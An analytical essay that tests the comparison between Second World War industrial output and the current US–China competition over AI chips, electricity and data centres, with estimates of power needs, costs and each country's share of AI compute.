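# Compute, chips and electricity as the industrial mass of AI competition

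## What industrial output did in 1939–45, and what is claimed for AI

Industrial mass is the quantity, as distinct from the quality, of war-relevant goods that a country can make, replace and keep in use. In the Second World War those goods were aircraft, tanks, ships and shells, and the Allies had far more of them than Germany, Italy and Japan. Advocates of a comparison with artificial intelligence (AI) hold that chips, the factories that make them (fabs) and the power stations that run them now play the same role in the rivalry between the United States and China as munitions output played in that war. They expect the country that can build and power the most computing hardware to wear the other down or leave it behind. The comparison depends on a particular account of how the Allies won, which historians have disputed for decades.

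### From national income to the front line

A country's weapons output depended first on its income. Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998) treats gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) and population as the ceiling on what a country could put into the war, and territory as a rough guide to how many of the necessary ores and fuels it could find at home. Grouping the great powers by their alliances in 1942, Harrison puts the Allies' combined GDP at 2.4 times that of the Axis in 1938, 2.0 times in 1941 and 3.1 times in 1944. Almost all of the Allied growth came from the United States, whose economy nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944.

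Income per head mattered as well as the size of the economy. China in 1938 had a GDP about 1.4 times that of the Japanese empire, but less than half the income per head, and its economy collapsed under attack. Harrison's explanation is that once factories in a poor country switch to making weapons, they have little left to sell to peasants, and food stops reaching the towns.

Governments then had to move income into war work. The United States spent 2 per cent of national income on the military in 1940 and 42 per cent in 1943. Germany's share rose from 23 per cent in 1939 to 70 per cent in 1943. Japan's reached 76 per cent in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed, while Italy's never exceeded 23 per cent. Japan and Italy both depended heavily on imports, which the Allied blockade cut off.

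The shift meant converting civilian plants to weapons production, which took planning and time. Before the war, the Soviet Union had subcontracted defence orders widely across civilian industry, which left it with a reserve of plants ready to convert at once, according to Harrison's *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988). After the German invasion, it also moved factories out of the invaders' path. American military planners surveyed manufacturers between the wars, and according to Tyler Hacker's *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet* (2025), over 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts went to firms they had surveyed. The Winchester company estimated that this early contact saved a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle. Even so, the planners had expected mobilisation to take 18 months, and many items took two to three years to reach full production.

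Production methods also affected output. American, Soviet and British plants made a limited range of standard weapons, with interchangeable parts and workers who needed little skill. German and Japanese industry relied more on small firms, craftsmen and continual improvement of the product. In Harrison's view, this kept German quantities small and costs high until industry began to change its methods in 1942–3. Ford's Willow Run plant, new in 1942, came close to its 1944 target of one B-24 bomber an hour. *Victory Under Scrutiny*, in Wilson Quarterly, reports that each bomber had some 1.55 million parts.

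The table below gives output in 1944. The aircraft and tank counts come from Harrison's 1998 chapter. The last column is Raymond Goldsmith's estimate of the output of all combat munitions, using American prices for every country, as reprinted in Harrison's 1988 article. Goldsmith was a former planning chief at the War Production Board, which ran American war production.

| Country | Combat aircraft | Tanks and self-propelled guns | All combat munitions ($ billion, US 1944 prices) |
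|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74,100 | 20,500 | 42 |
| Soviet Union | 33,200 | 29,000 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 22,700 | 4,600 | 11 |
| Germany | 34,100 | 18,300 | 17 |
| Japan | 21,000 | 400 | 6 |
| Ratio, these Allies to these Axis powers | 2.4 : 1 | 2.9 : 1 | 3.0 : 1 |

The Allies' lead in munitions was recent. Goldsmith estimates that from 1935 to 1939 Germany bought about $2.4 billion of munitions a year, as much as the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union combined. By 1944 German output had risen about sevenfold, while American output had risen 140-fold from almost nothing.

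The historian Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that Allied air and sea power destroyed over half of the Axis's equipment before it reached the traditional battlefield. A VoxEU column sets out his argument in phases. The first is "pre-production destruction", the attacks that stopped factories from building weapons, and later phases cover losses in transit and deployment. According to Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of World War II* (2020), the Axis lost as many aircraft on the way to the front as in direct combat, and Japan at times lost up to twice as many outside combat as in it. If O'Brien is right, Allied forces faced far fewer German and Japanese weapons than the table shows.

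The last step was replacing losses, which is why even enormous battles could settle so little by themselves. At Kursk in 1943 the Germans lost about 350 armoured vehicles in the ten most intense days, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which discusses O'Brien's book. In the two months around the battle they lost 1,331 on the whole Eastern Front. German factories built more than 12,000 that year, or about 1,000 a month, so Germany could have kept replacing losses at that rate for as long as the factories ran. It could not keep up once it was losing equipment in the factory, in transit and at the front at once, against opponents who made three times as much. Harrison writes that after 1942 force levels and losses rose together, and that the Allies had the greater capacity to take risks, recover from their mistakes and replace what they lost.

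### Resources, or what each side did with them

Harrison splits the war in two. Until the end of 1941 or some way into 1942, surprise, speed and fighting skill let Germany and Japan repeatedly defeat a richer coalition. The larger economies gained the advantage only after that. John Ellis took a harder line in *Brute Force* (1990). He concluded that neither Germany nor Japan had any real hope once the Allies had survived Dunkirk, the Battle of Britain and Pearl Harbor. The Kirkus review summarises the other half of his case, that Allied commanders used their vast stocks of equipment badly and won anyway.

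Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) argues that the production figures did not make the result a foregone conclusion. The Allies won, he writes in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, because they "turned their economic strength into effective fighting power". In 1943 Germany produced 340 million tons of coal and 30 million tons of steel, against 90 million and 8 million for the Soviet Union, yet by Overy's count it built 17,000 tanks to the Soviet 24,000. (Harrison's count for Germany that year is lower, at 10,700.) Overy attributes Germany's failure to turn these materials into more weapons to how the Nazi state worked. Agencies competed with one another, the air force's procurement chief insisted that even heavy bombers be able to dive-bomb, and Hitler's rocket programme used resources equal to nearly a year's output of conventional aircraft. At sea, Overy argues,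 better tactics and technology beat the German submarines before numbers mattered. War Room's *With such overwhelming numbers, how could the Allies not win?* quotes him on this, though its reviewer, Heather Venable, notes that he never details how the Allies learned so fast.

Harrison's own tables contain some of the best evidence for Overy. In 1942 Soviet GDP was about two thirds of Germany's, and both countries devoted a little over 60 per cent of national income to the war. Multiplying GDP by that share gives a German war effort of roughly $260 billion in 1990 prices and a Soviet one of roughly $170 billion. Yet Soviet factories produced $11.5 billion of munitions to Germany's $8.5 billion, and 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200. Different spending priorities explain part of this. The Soviet Union spent 2.6 roubles on munitions for every rouble of military pay, while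 Germany spent only 0.9 marks for every mark of pay. Low conscript pay inflates the Soviet ratio, but the difference in priorities was real and predated the war.

As noted in the Wilson Quarterly review, Overy still relies partly on the resource explanation. He treats Midway and Stalingrad as decisive largely because they sped up an already steepening decline in Axis material strength. O'Brien, by contrast, places the decisive fighting entirely away from the Eastern Front. Harrison, reviewing O'Brien's work, saw much merit in this reinterpretation but returned to the question of what the Eastern Front had contributed.

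Harrison's comparison of the war's theatres helps reconcile the two positions. In the Pacific and the Mediterranean, the Allied margin in resources was so wide that it made no difference whether Italy mobilised 20 per cent of its income or Japan 70 per cent. On the Eastern Front, the two economies were closely matched, so the degree of mobilisation could decide the outcome. Had Germany mobilised 60 per cent and the Soviet Union only 30, Germany would have won. Conversion therefore matters most where resources are close. Which case the rivalry between the United States and China resembles depends on what one counts, because the United States is far ahead in AI chips and China is ahead in manufacturing.

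### The hardware, and the claim

The AI accelerator, or AI chip, is the counterpart of the aircraft or the tank. It is a processor for the massive parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip typically draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, feeds it data. HBM is the most expensive component, but the expense is justified because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data.

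Compute is the computing power that these chips supply. It is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s) for a stock of chips, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication, and in total operations for a job. AI companies use compute mainly for training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference* defines inference as running the trained model on new input to produce an output, such as an answer to a user's question.

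Chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same rated arithmetic speed. In the third quarter of 2026, the American firm Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* converts into 2 million H100e, or about two and a half H100s per TPU. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, which can make a large difference. Epoch AI also estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Like a tank count, an H100e total is indispensable for a first comparison but leaves out much of what determines how the equipment performs.

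Benson Pham, a political science graduate, makes the wartime comparison explicitly in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly, as AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and writes that American primacy in the race to build it relies "no longer on steel or rubber, but on compute and energy". He grants that the United States leads in compute (Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China) but doubts that the lead will sustain itself. He lists physical obstacles: single data centre campuses now need gigawatts of power, a rack of AI hardware draws 70 to 80 kilowatts compared with 8 to 15 for an ordinary rack, and the wait for a grid connection is up to seven years in some places.

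Pham argues that no single firm can overcome those obstacles, so he proposes a National AGI Consortium, a federally chartered body led by industry. It would be modeled on the War Production Board, SEMATECH (the chip-industry consortium of the 1980s and 1990s) and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency). The consortium would coordinate power, permits and shared compute, pay for research that no firm has reason to fund alone, and run competitive procurement. It would not build its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

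Pham answers critics who say that government distorts markets, that it wastes money and that special interests capture its programmes. These objections concern whether Washington could run such a mobilisation, not whether a larger stock of chips and power stations would do to China what a larger stock of bombers did to Germany, which the Hamiltonian Journal essay largely takes for granted. Pham closes by arguing that the country that consolidates AI infrastructure first will set the terms of the century. This departs from the wartime pattern, in which the United States was the last of the great powers to arm and won by outlasting Germany and Japan, which had started earlier and staked everything on an early win.

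Defence analysts who study the American wartime mobilisation are more wary of using it as a model. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), a monograph for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, attributes the American production record mainly to circumstances: years to prepare before the most demanding campaigns, a homeland mostly safe from attack, control of vast raw materials, and the world's largest reserve of commercial plant to convert. Hacker concludes that the Arsenal of Democracy is "more useful as an aspiration than as a model", even though he is writing about missiles and shells, whose production resembles that of 1944 much more closely than AI does.

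### Four conditions

Taken together, the wartime evidence suggests that output decided the outcome because four conditions held. Each can serve as a test for AI:

1. Attrition: does the contest use up equipment, so that each side has to keep replacing it?
2. Substitution: can more units make up for worse ones?
3. Duration: does the contest last longer than it takes to build new capacity?
4. Reach: are the factories, and the supplies they need, beyond the rival's grasp?

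The likeness seems weakest on attrition, because AI chips are not lost in combat. A chip works for years in a data centre and produces something else, which makes it more like a machine tool than a shell. Each of the six powers in Harrison's study, and France as well, ended the war with more machine tools than it had before. Developers retire AI chips because better ones become available. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading design and the last frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) that a developer trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. Many older chips stay in use for other work after that.

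Growth, however, has much the same effect as losses. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, on Epoch AI's figures. If the total stock grows at the same rate, last year's stock is 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, of this year's, and 60 per cent of all compute is less than a year old. If a country stopped adding chips, its share would shrink within a year or two even if it lost none. Current production would then matter as much as it did in 1943, but only for as long as the growth continues.

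In the war, the Allies substituted quantity for quality, but they needed a large numerical advantage. They knew that they could not make better soldiers, guns, ships or aircraft than the Germans or Japanese, but they could make more. In the west and the Pacific, the British and Americans took until 1943 to build up a superiority of about three to one. The Red Army, which fought better than anyone had expected, managed with less. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents treats quantity as a perfect substitute for quality, so ten chips at a tenth of the speed count as one H100. That may be nearly right for inference, where separate users' requests can go to separate machines. Training a large model is harder to divide because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results as they work on one job, so slow memory or connections can cancel much of the advantage of having more chips.

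The Axis planned to win before its enemies had time to mobilise, using Blitzkrieg, the German method of sudden combined attack. This failed in the Soviet Union in 1941–2. Had it succeeded there, much of the Allied output in the table would never have been produced. For AI, the questions are how long new fabs and power plants take to build, and whether an early lead could settle the competition before they are ready. The seven-year wait for a grid connection that Pham cites, an extreme case, is longer than the whole war. If a first mover really can fix the terms of the century, as he believes, capacity that arrives late matters little, and the capacity in place at the start matters far more than the ability to expand it.

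American factories stood in what Hacker calls a "virtually impregnable homeland", while the Allies bombed and blockaded German and Japanese ones. He considers the American homeland vulnerable today to cyber operations, sabotage, and conventional and nuclear strikes. AI chip production is exposed in a different way, because the most important factories are outside the United States. Ford built its bombers at Willow Run, in Michigan, whereas Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their chip designs to a single company, TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan.

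## How electricity and chips combine into usable computing power

An AI chip does no work until a data centre supplies it with electricity, carries off its heat and connects it to other chips. Neither a count of a country's chips nor a count of its power stations is enough to tell how much AI work it can do. The two combine roughly as follows:

usable compute = u × min(C, P ÷ p)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets, and the letters stand for:

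- C, the combined rated speed of the installed chips, in H100e;
- P, the IT power, meaning the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, in kilowatts;
- p, the IT power that each H100e of chips needs, in kilowatts;
- u, the share of rated speed that the chips achieve on real work.

The scarcer input, chips or electricity, is the binding constraint on usable computing power. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100e of chips that need 2 kW per H100e, or 200 megawatts (MW) of IT power in total. With 150 MW, it can run only 75,000 H100e, and buying more chips would not add usable computing power. With 250 MW, it can run all its chips and has 50 MW left over, so another power plant would not help.

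*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that chips could end up in warehouses if their delivery dates are fixed and the power arrives late. In China, data centres are more often what sits idle. Many are unused partly because they lack advanced chips and partly because demand has yet to arrive, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*.

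IT power, P, is more than a site's chips use but less than the site takes from the grid. Epoch AI broke down the difference for Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load. The whole server draws 1.53 watts for every watt its processors draw. Switches and other equipment between the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply it again by 1.4, so the site needs 2.44 watts for each watt its processors draw. The factor of 1.4 is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). Multiplying IT power by it gives the power that a power station has to supply.

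The share u combines several losses, starting with the time chips spend waiting for data. Huawei reported that a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 of its Ascend processors used roughly 30 per cent of their rated speed. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, combines that figure with an assumption that failures, restarts and delays limit a large cluster to making progress for only 40 to 75 per cent of the elapsed time. This leaves 12 to 22 per cent of the rated speed. Clusters that serve many customers also lose time when chips have no work. Typical utilisation in these clusters is 30 to 40 per cent, according to interface's *From Chips to Grids*, while cooling and networking keep drawing power even when the chips are idle.

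Software can change u more than any of this. In tests that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per processor with one program managing the inference and 9,228 with another, nearly a fivefold difference. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

### Making up for weaker chips with electricity

An operator has some choice over p until it buys its chips, after which p is more or less fixed. Chips from an older manufacturing process need more electricity for the same arithmetic, so a country with plenty of power and poor chips can install more of them and accept the larger electricity bill.

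Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best-documented attempt. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips into one machine. Its natural rival is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 processors. The comparison below draws mainly on *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), with prices and memory speeds from ChinaTalk. One petaflop per second (PFLOPS) is a million billion operations a second, measured here in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

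| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Total compute (PFLOPS) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Compute per chip (PFLOPS) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 560–600 | 3.9–4.1 |
| Power per PFLOPS (kW) | 0.8 | 1.9–2.0 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Price ($ million) | 2.6 | 8 | 3.1 |

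The power figure is a range because the sources disagree. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives about 560 kW, which fits the 2.3-fold efficiency penalty in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Patel and colleagues' 2.5-fold penalty fits a draw of about 600 kW. By either estimate, Huawei built a faster machine than Nvidia's from chips that are each a third as fast, but it needed more chips and more than twice the electricity per operation.

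ChinaTalk estimated the computing power of a 400 MW data centre fitted with either Nvidia or Huawei hardware. Cooling and ordinary servers leave 312 MW for AI hardware, enough for 2,154 Nvidia racks or 520 Huawei CloudMatrix systems. At rated speed, the Nvidia site would deliver about 388,000 PFLOPS and the Huawei site 156,000. The gap narrows if memory bandwidth is the limit. ChinaTalk assumes that a typical training job performs 200 operations for each byte it fetches from memory, which gives totals of roughly 248,000 and 128,000 PFLOPS.

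A Chinese operator could use more electricity to compensate for less efficient chips, but only if it could get enough of them. To match the American site's rated speed, it would need about 1,290 CloudMatrix systems and some 460 MW of additional power. At the 6 cents per kilowatt-hour that ChinaTalk assumes for Chinese industry, the extra electricity would cost about $240 million a year even if the machines ran continuously. That is affordable beside the hardware, which would cost $10 billion (Nvidia's would cost $5.6 billion). Obtaining the chips would be harder, because the site would need nearly 500,000 Ascends, a third of all the units that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

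According to Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI*, CloudMatrix would not compete in the United States or Europe, where power is short, but it might in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates if Nvidia's chips were hard to get.

### What large linked systems gain and lose

Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by making several hundred of them behave like one large processor. Chips exchange results far faster inside one linked system than between systems. In Nvidia's rack, each processor can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack, according to Epoch AI. Programmers therefore try to keep the busiest exchanges within a single rack of 72 processors.

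CloudMatrix is slower per chip, at about 400 gigabytes a second, but it maintains that speed across all 384 chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which twelve racks hold 48 servers of eight chips each. Four more racks hold only switches, with enough links for every chip to transmit at full rate at the same time. Moving data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 per cent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. A second network connects one CloudMatrix to another, and a third handles storage and outside traffic.

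This suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks (experts), only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each layer. On CloudMatrix, Huawei's engineers spread the experts and some duplicates over 320 processor dies, one to a die, so that no die had to work through several in turn. Each Ascend chip then generated 1,943 tokens a second, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek averaged on Nvidia's H800. Zuo and colleagues found the Huawei system more efficient per unit of rated speed than the H800 and H100 were in published results.

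That is a respectable value of u, but it needs some discounting because most of the team work for Huawei, the tests covered inference and not training, and the Nvidia chips were a generation older than those in the NVL72. Output per chip also fell sharply, to 538 tokens a second, when the engineers required each token within 15 milliseconds instead of 50.

The losses begin with the cabling. Copper works over the short distances inside a rack, but a system that fills 16 racks needs optical links, and CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a comparable machine, the 256-chip "Ranger", in 2022 but dropped it. Patel and colleagues attribute the decision to the cost, power consumption and unreliability of the transceivers and the two-tier network. Reliability worsens as the number of transceivers grows. If each had a one in 10,000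 chance of failing on a given day (an invented figure), a system with 72 of them would have a failure on fewer than one day in a hundred, while a system with 6,912 would have one on about half of all days. Good software can route around a dead link, but only after detecting it.

Huawei's next design, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to give every chip a clear path to every other. Instead, it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, while distant ones share links that may be congested. Epoch AI points out that the advertised bandwidth of about 1 terabyte a second is therefore how fast a chip can send data into the network, not how fast the data reaches a chip at the far end. Huawei has not published the figures needed to determine how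 well the system performs.

How much of this matters depends on the software that assigns work to the chips, which is Huawei's weakest area. Its programming system, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on hand, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan has since reported training LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible, but Meituan did not disclose how long the run took or what share of the chips' peak speed it achieved.

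The number of Huawei chips needed to match one Nvidia chip therefore depends on the job. In Cunningham's model, Nvidia's GB300 has about three times the inference output of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, and eight to ten times its training output. A training run of the size he estimates for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of the Huawei chips and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. His estimate for the Huawei run ranges from 33 to 146 days, entirely because of uncertainty about u.

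### A worked example: Horinger and Colossus 2

Two real sites provide values of p. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or 2.1 kW per H100e. Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI and uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1.112 million H100e on 946 MW, or 0.85 kW per H100e. Horinger therefore needs 2.5 times as much power for the same rated compute, in line with Patel and colleagues' figure for CloudMatrix. This agreement is reassuring, but the two calculations are not fully independent because both rely on the chips' specifications.

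Epoch AI also estimates, based mainly on memory supply, that Huawei will make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s (H100e) in 2026. At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kW per H100e, those chips would need about 1.85 gigawatts (GW).

Newer chips unexpectedly push that figure up. A further building at Horinger, due in early 2028, should add about 37,000 H100e of Ascend 950DTs with 135 MW of power, or 3.6 kW per H100e. At that rate Huawei's 2026 output would need 3.2 GW. Part of the increase comes from how Epoch AI calculates H100e. It rates the 910C at about 0.8 of an H100 based on 16-bit work, because the chip cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. It rates the 950DT at about 0.5 based on 8-bit work. Yet the 950DT has faster memory, and inference often depends on memory more than on arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about a third of the 910C's energy per token, which would put it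 level with the GB300. Power per H100e is therefore a poor guide to how much energy the newer chips will use for inference. It is still adequate for a cautious estimate of the power they need, and since most of the Ascends made in 2026 belong to the 950 family, the upper figure of 3.2 GW is probably closer to the truth.

Cooling and other overheads, at 1.4 times IT power, bring the requirement to between 2.6 and 4.5 GW.

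Patel and colleagues write that China has added the equivalent of the whole American grid since 2011. The American grid has well over 1,000 GW of generating capacity, so China has added an average of at least 70 GW a year over 14 years, and the recent pace is faster. Solar and wind farms deliver much less than their rated capacity. If all the new capacity were solar and averaged one eighth of its rating, 70 GW would supply nearly 9 GW on average, about twice the upper estimate of the power needed for all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Factories, cars and air conditioners also use the new electricity, and a data centre running on solar needs other plants or storage at night. Even so, Huawei would have to double its output before it needed more power than this deliberately low estimate provides.

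The same calculation gives a quite different result for Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. At Colossus 2's 0.85 kW each, these would need almost 20 GW of IT power, or 27 GW with cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips should reduce Nvidia's total, since the efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40 per cent a year. If all of Nvidia's 2026 output were 40 per cent more efficient than Colossus 2's chips, it would need about 20 GW with cooling. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, but Rubin makes up only part of the year's shipments.

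| | Huawei's 2026 output | Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Rated compute (million H100e) | 0.88 | 23 |
| IT power per H100e (kW) | 2.1–3.6 | 0.85 |
| IT power needed (GW) | 1.9–3.2 | 20 |
| With cooling, at 1.4 times (GW) | 2.6–4.5 | 27 |

Nvidia sells chips to many countries. If the United States took its usual 72 per cent, it would need 14 to 20 GW of power to run a single year's purchases from Nvidia alone.

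In the production relation, China is limited by C, while the United States has so many chips on the way that P ÷ p could become the smaller number. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. DeepSeek, for example, is building a site in Inner Mongolia that should eventually draw power on the scale of a gigawatt. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there for inference. At the power per chip projected for Horinger, these would use roughly 0.3 GW. The timetable depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips.

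### Why delay costs more than electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so cheap Chinese power is not a serious advantage. Epoch AI modelled an American data centre with 1 GW of IT power and put its cost at $8.5 billion a year, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71 per cent and an average PUE of 1.14 (lower than the 1.4 above, which applies at peak). This gives an annual power bill of about $590 million, or 7 per cent of the total. The lifespan of the chips matters far more. Replacing them after three years would raise the annual cost to about $13 billion, an increase more than seven times as large as that from doubling the price of electricity.

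Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that IT equipment makes up about 80 per cent of capital spending on a current data centre. This equipment costs much the same around the world. In ChinaTalk's comparison of 400 MW data centres, three years of electricity costs about $350 million in China and just under $600 million in the United States. The Chinese operator also saves $1.6 billion through cheaper construction, several times its saving on electricity.

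What does matter is when the power arrives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre over twelve years, worth about $10 billion to its American owner, and changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 550 |
| Doubled electricity price | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
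| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

Delay is expensive because such a site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Postponed income is worth less, and the owner may meanwhile be paying interest on money it has already borrowed. An AI developer also trains its next model later and falls behind competitors that did not wait.

The paper calls its conclusions tentative. Its model covers ten countries, not including China, and depends on the price of computing power staying high. The paper acknowledges that electricity prices would matter more if profits were thinner. But the ranking fits the growth rates described earlier. At those rates, a country that opened all its new sites a year late would fall far behind.

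Many American developers generate their own electricity from gas turbines beside the data centre, which in most places costs more than grid power but can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval would come faster there, according to Epoch AI. Work on the land began in February 2025, next to an existing building, and the first 278,000 H100e were running by October. By June 2026 the site had four times as many. At Horinger, in China, each building has taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and the whole campus reached 81,000 H100e only in August 2026. By this measure, the United States has turned electricity into computing power much faster than China, even though its electricity is scarcer, because it had the chips to install.

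## How many AI chips each country has

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 15 per cent, while most put the American share near three quarters. Part of the spread comes from measurement error, but more of it comes from differences in how analysts assign chips to countries. If an American company owns a chip in a Malaysian data centre and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip counts as Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user.

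### Accounts, customs records and satellite images

Most counts of AI chips start from the accounts of the companies that sell them. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the revenue that firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom report, together with analysts' estimates and press coverage, as *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. Another Epoch AI database, *AI Chip Owners*, divides the chips among their buyers. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each input from a plausible range and calculate the total. The middle result is the estimate, and the spread of results gives the margin of error. By this method, Chinese firms owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

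Vendors' accounts do not show where a chip is or who uses it. Smuggled chips appear as sales to somebody else, and Epoch AI leaves them out of the Chinese total. A vendor also books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may start running months later. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

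Customs records give a better idea of location. Plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of the world's supply crosses a border on its way to a data centre. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines the trade records with estimates of China's own production to produce the shares quoted earlier: since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18 per cent by number. If 18 per cent of the chips supply 10 per cent of the compute, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. But customs data depend on honest declarations and do not show who owns or rents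 a chip.

For the largest sites, analysts can work from satellite images and building permits, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. An earlier survey of large AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total computing performance in its dataset and China had 15 per cent. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. That caution applies more to the amount of Chinese compute than to the 15 per cent share, which could be too high or too low because the survey also missed clusters in other countries.

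### From 5 per cent to 14

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, tries to count all the compute that Chinese developers can use, wherever it is, and arrives at 2.8 million H100e in 2026. The last column below keeps a running total of his categories and compares it with the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold worldwide.

| Chips | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Running total, share of world |
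|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 6.8% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 190,000–1.3 million | 9.1% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 14.2% |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The published shares differ mostly because they count different categories of the chips in this table. Epoch AI's ownership data cover legal imports and Chinese-made chips, but Huawei is the only Chinese designer they include. If the other Chinese designers' chips (about 200,000 H100e) are left out, ChinaTalk's figures for those two categories add up to 5.8 per cent, close to Epoch AI's 5. All the chips on Chinese soil, including smuggled ones, make up 9 per cent, near the 10 per cent in the import data. That comparison is less exact, because the import data run into 2026 and may miss some smuggled chips. Including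 rented chips raises the share to 14 per cent, which is closer to a seventh than to the eighth ChinaTalk gives. Across ChinaTalk's range, the share would run from 9 to 24 per cent.

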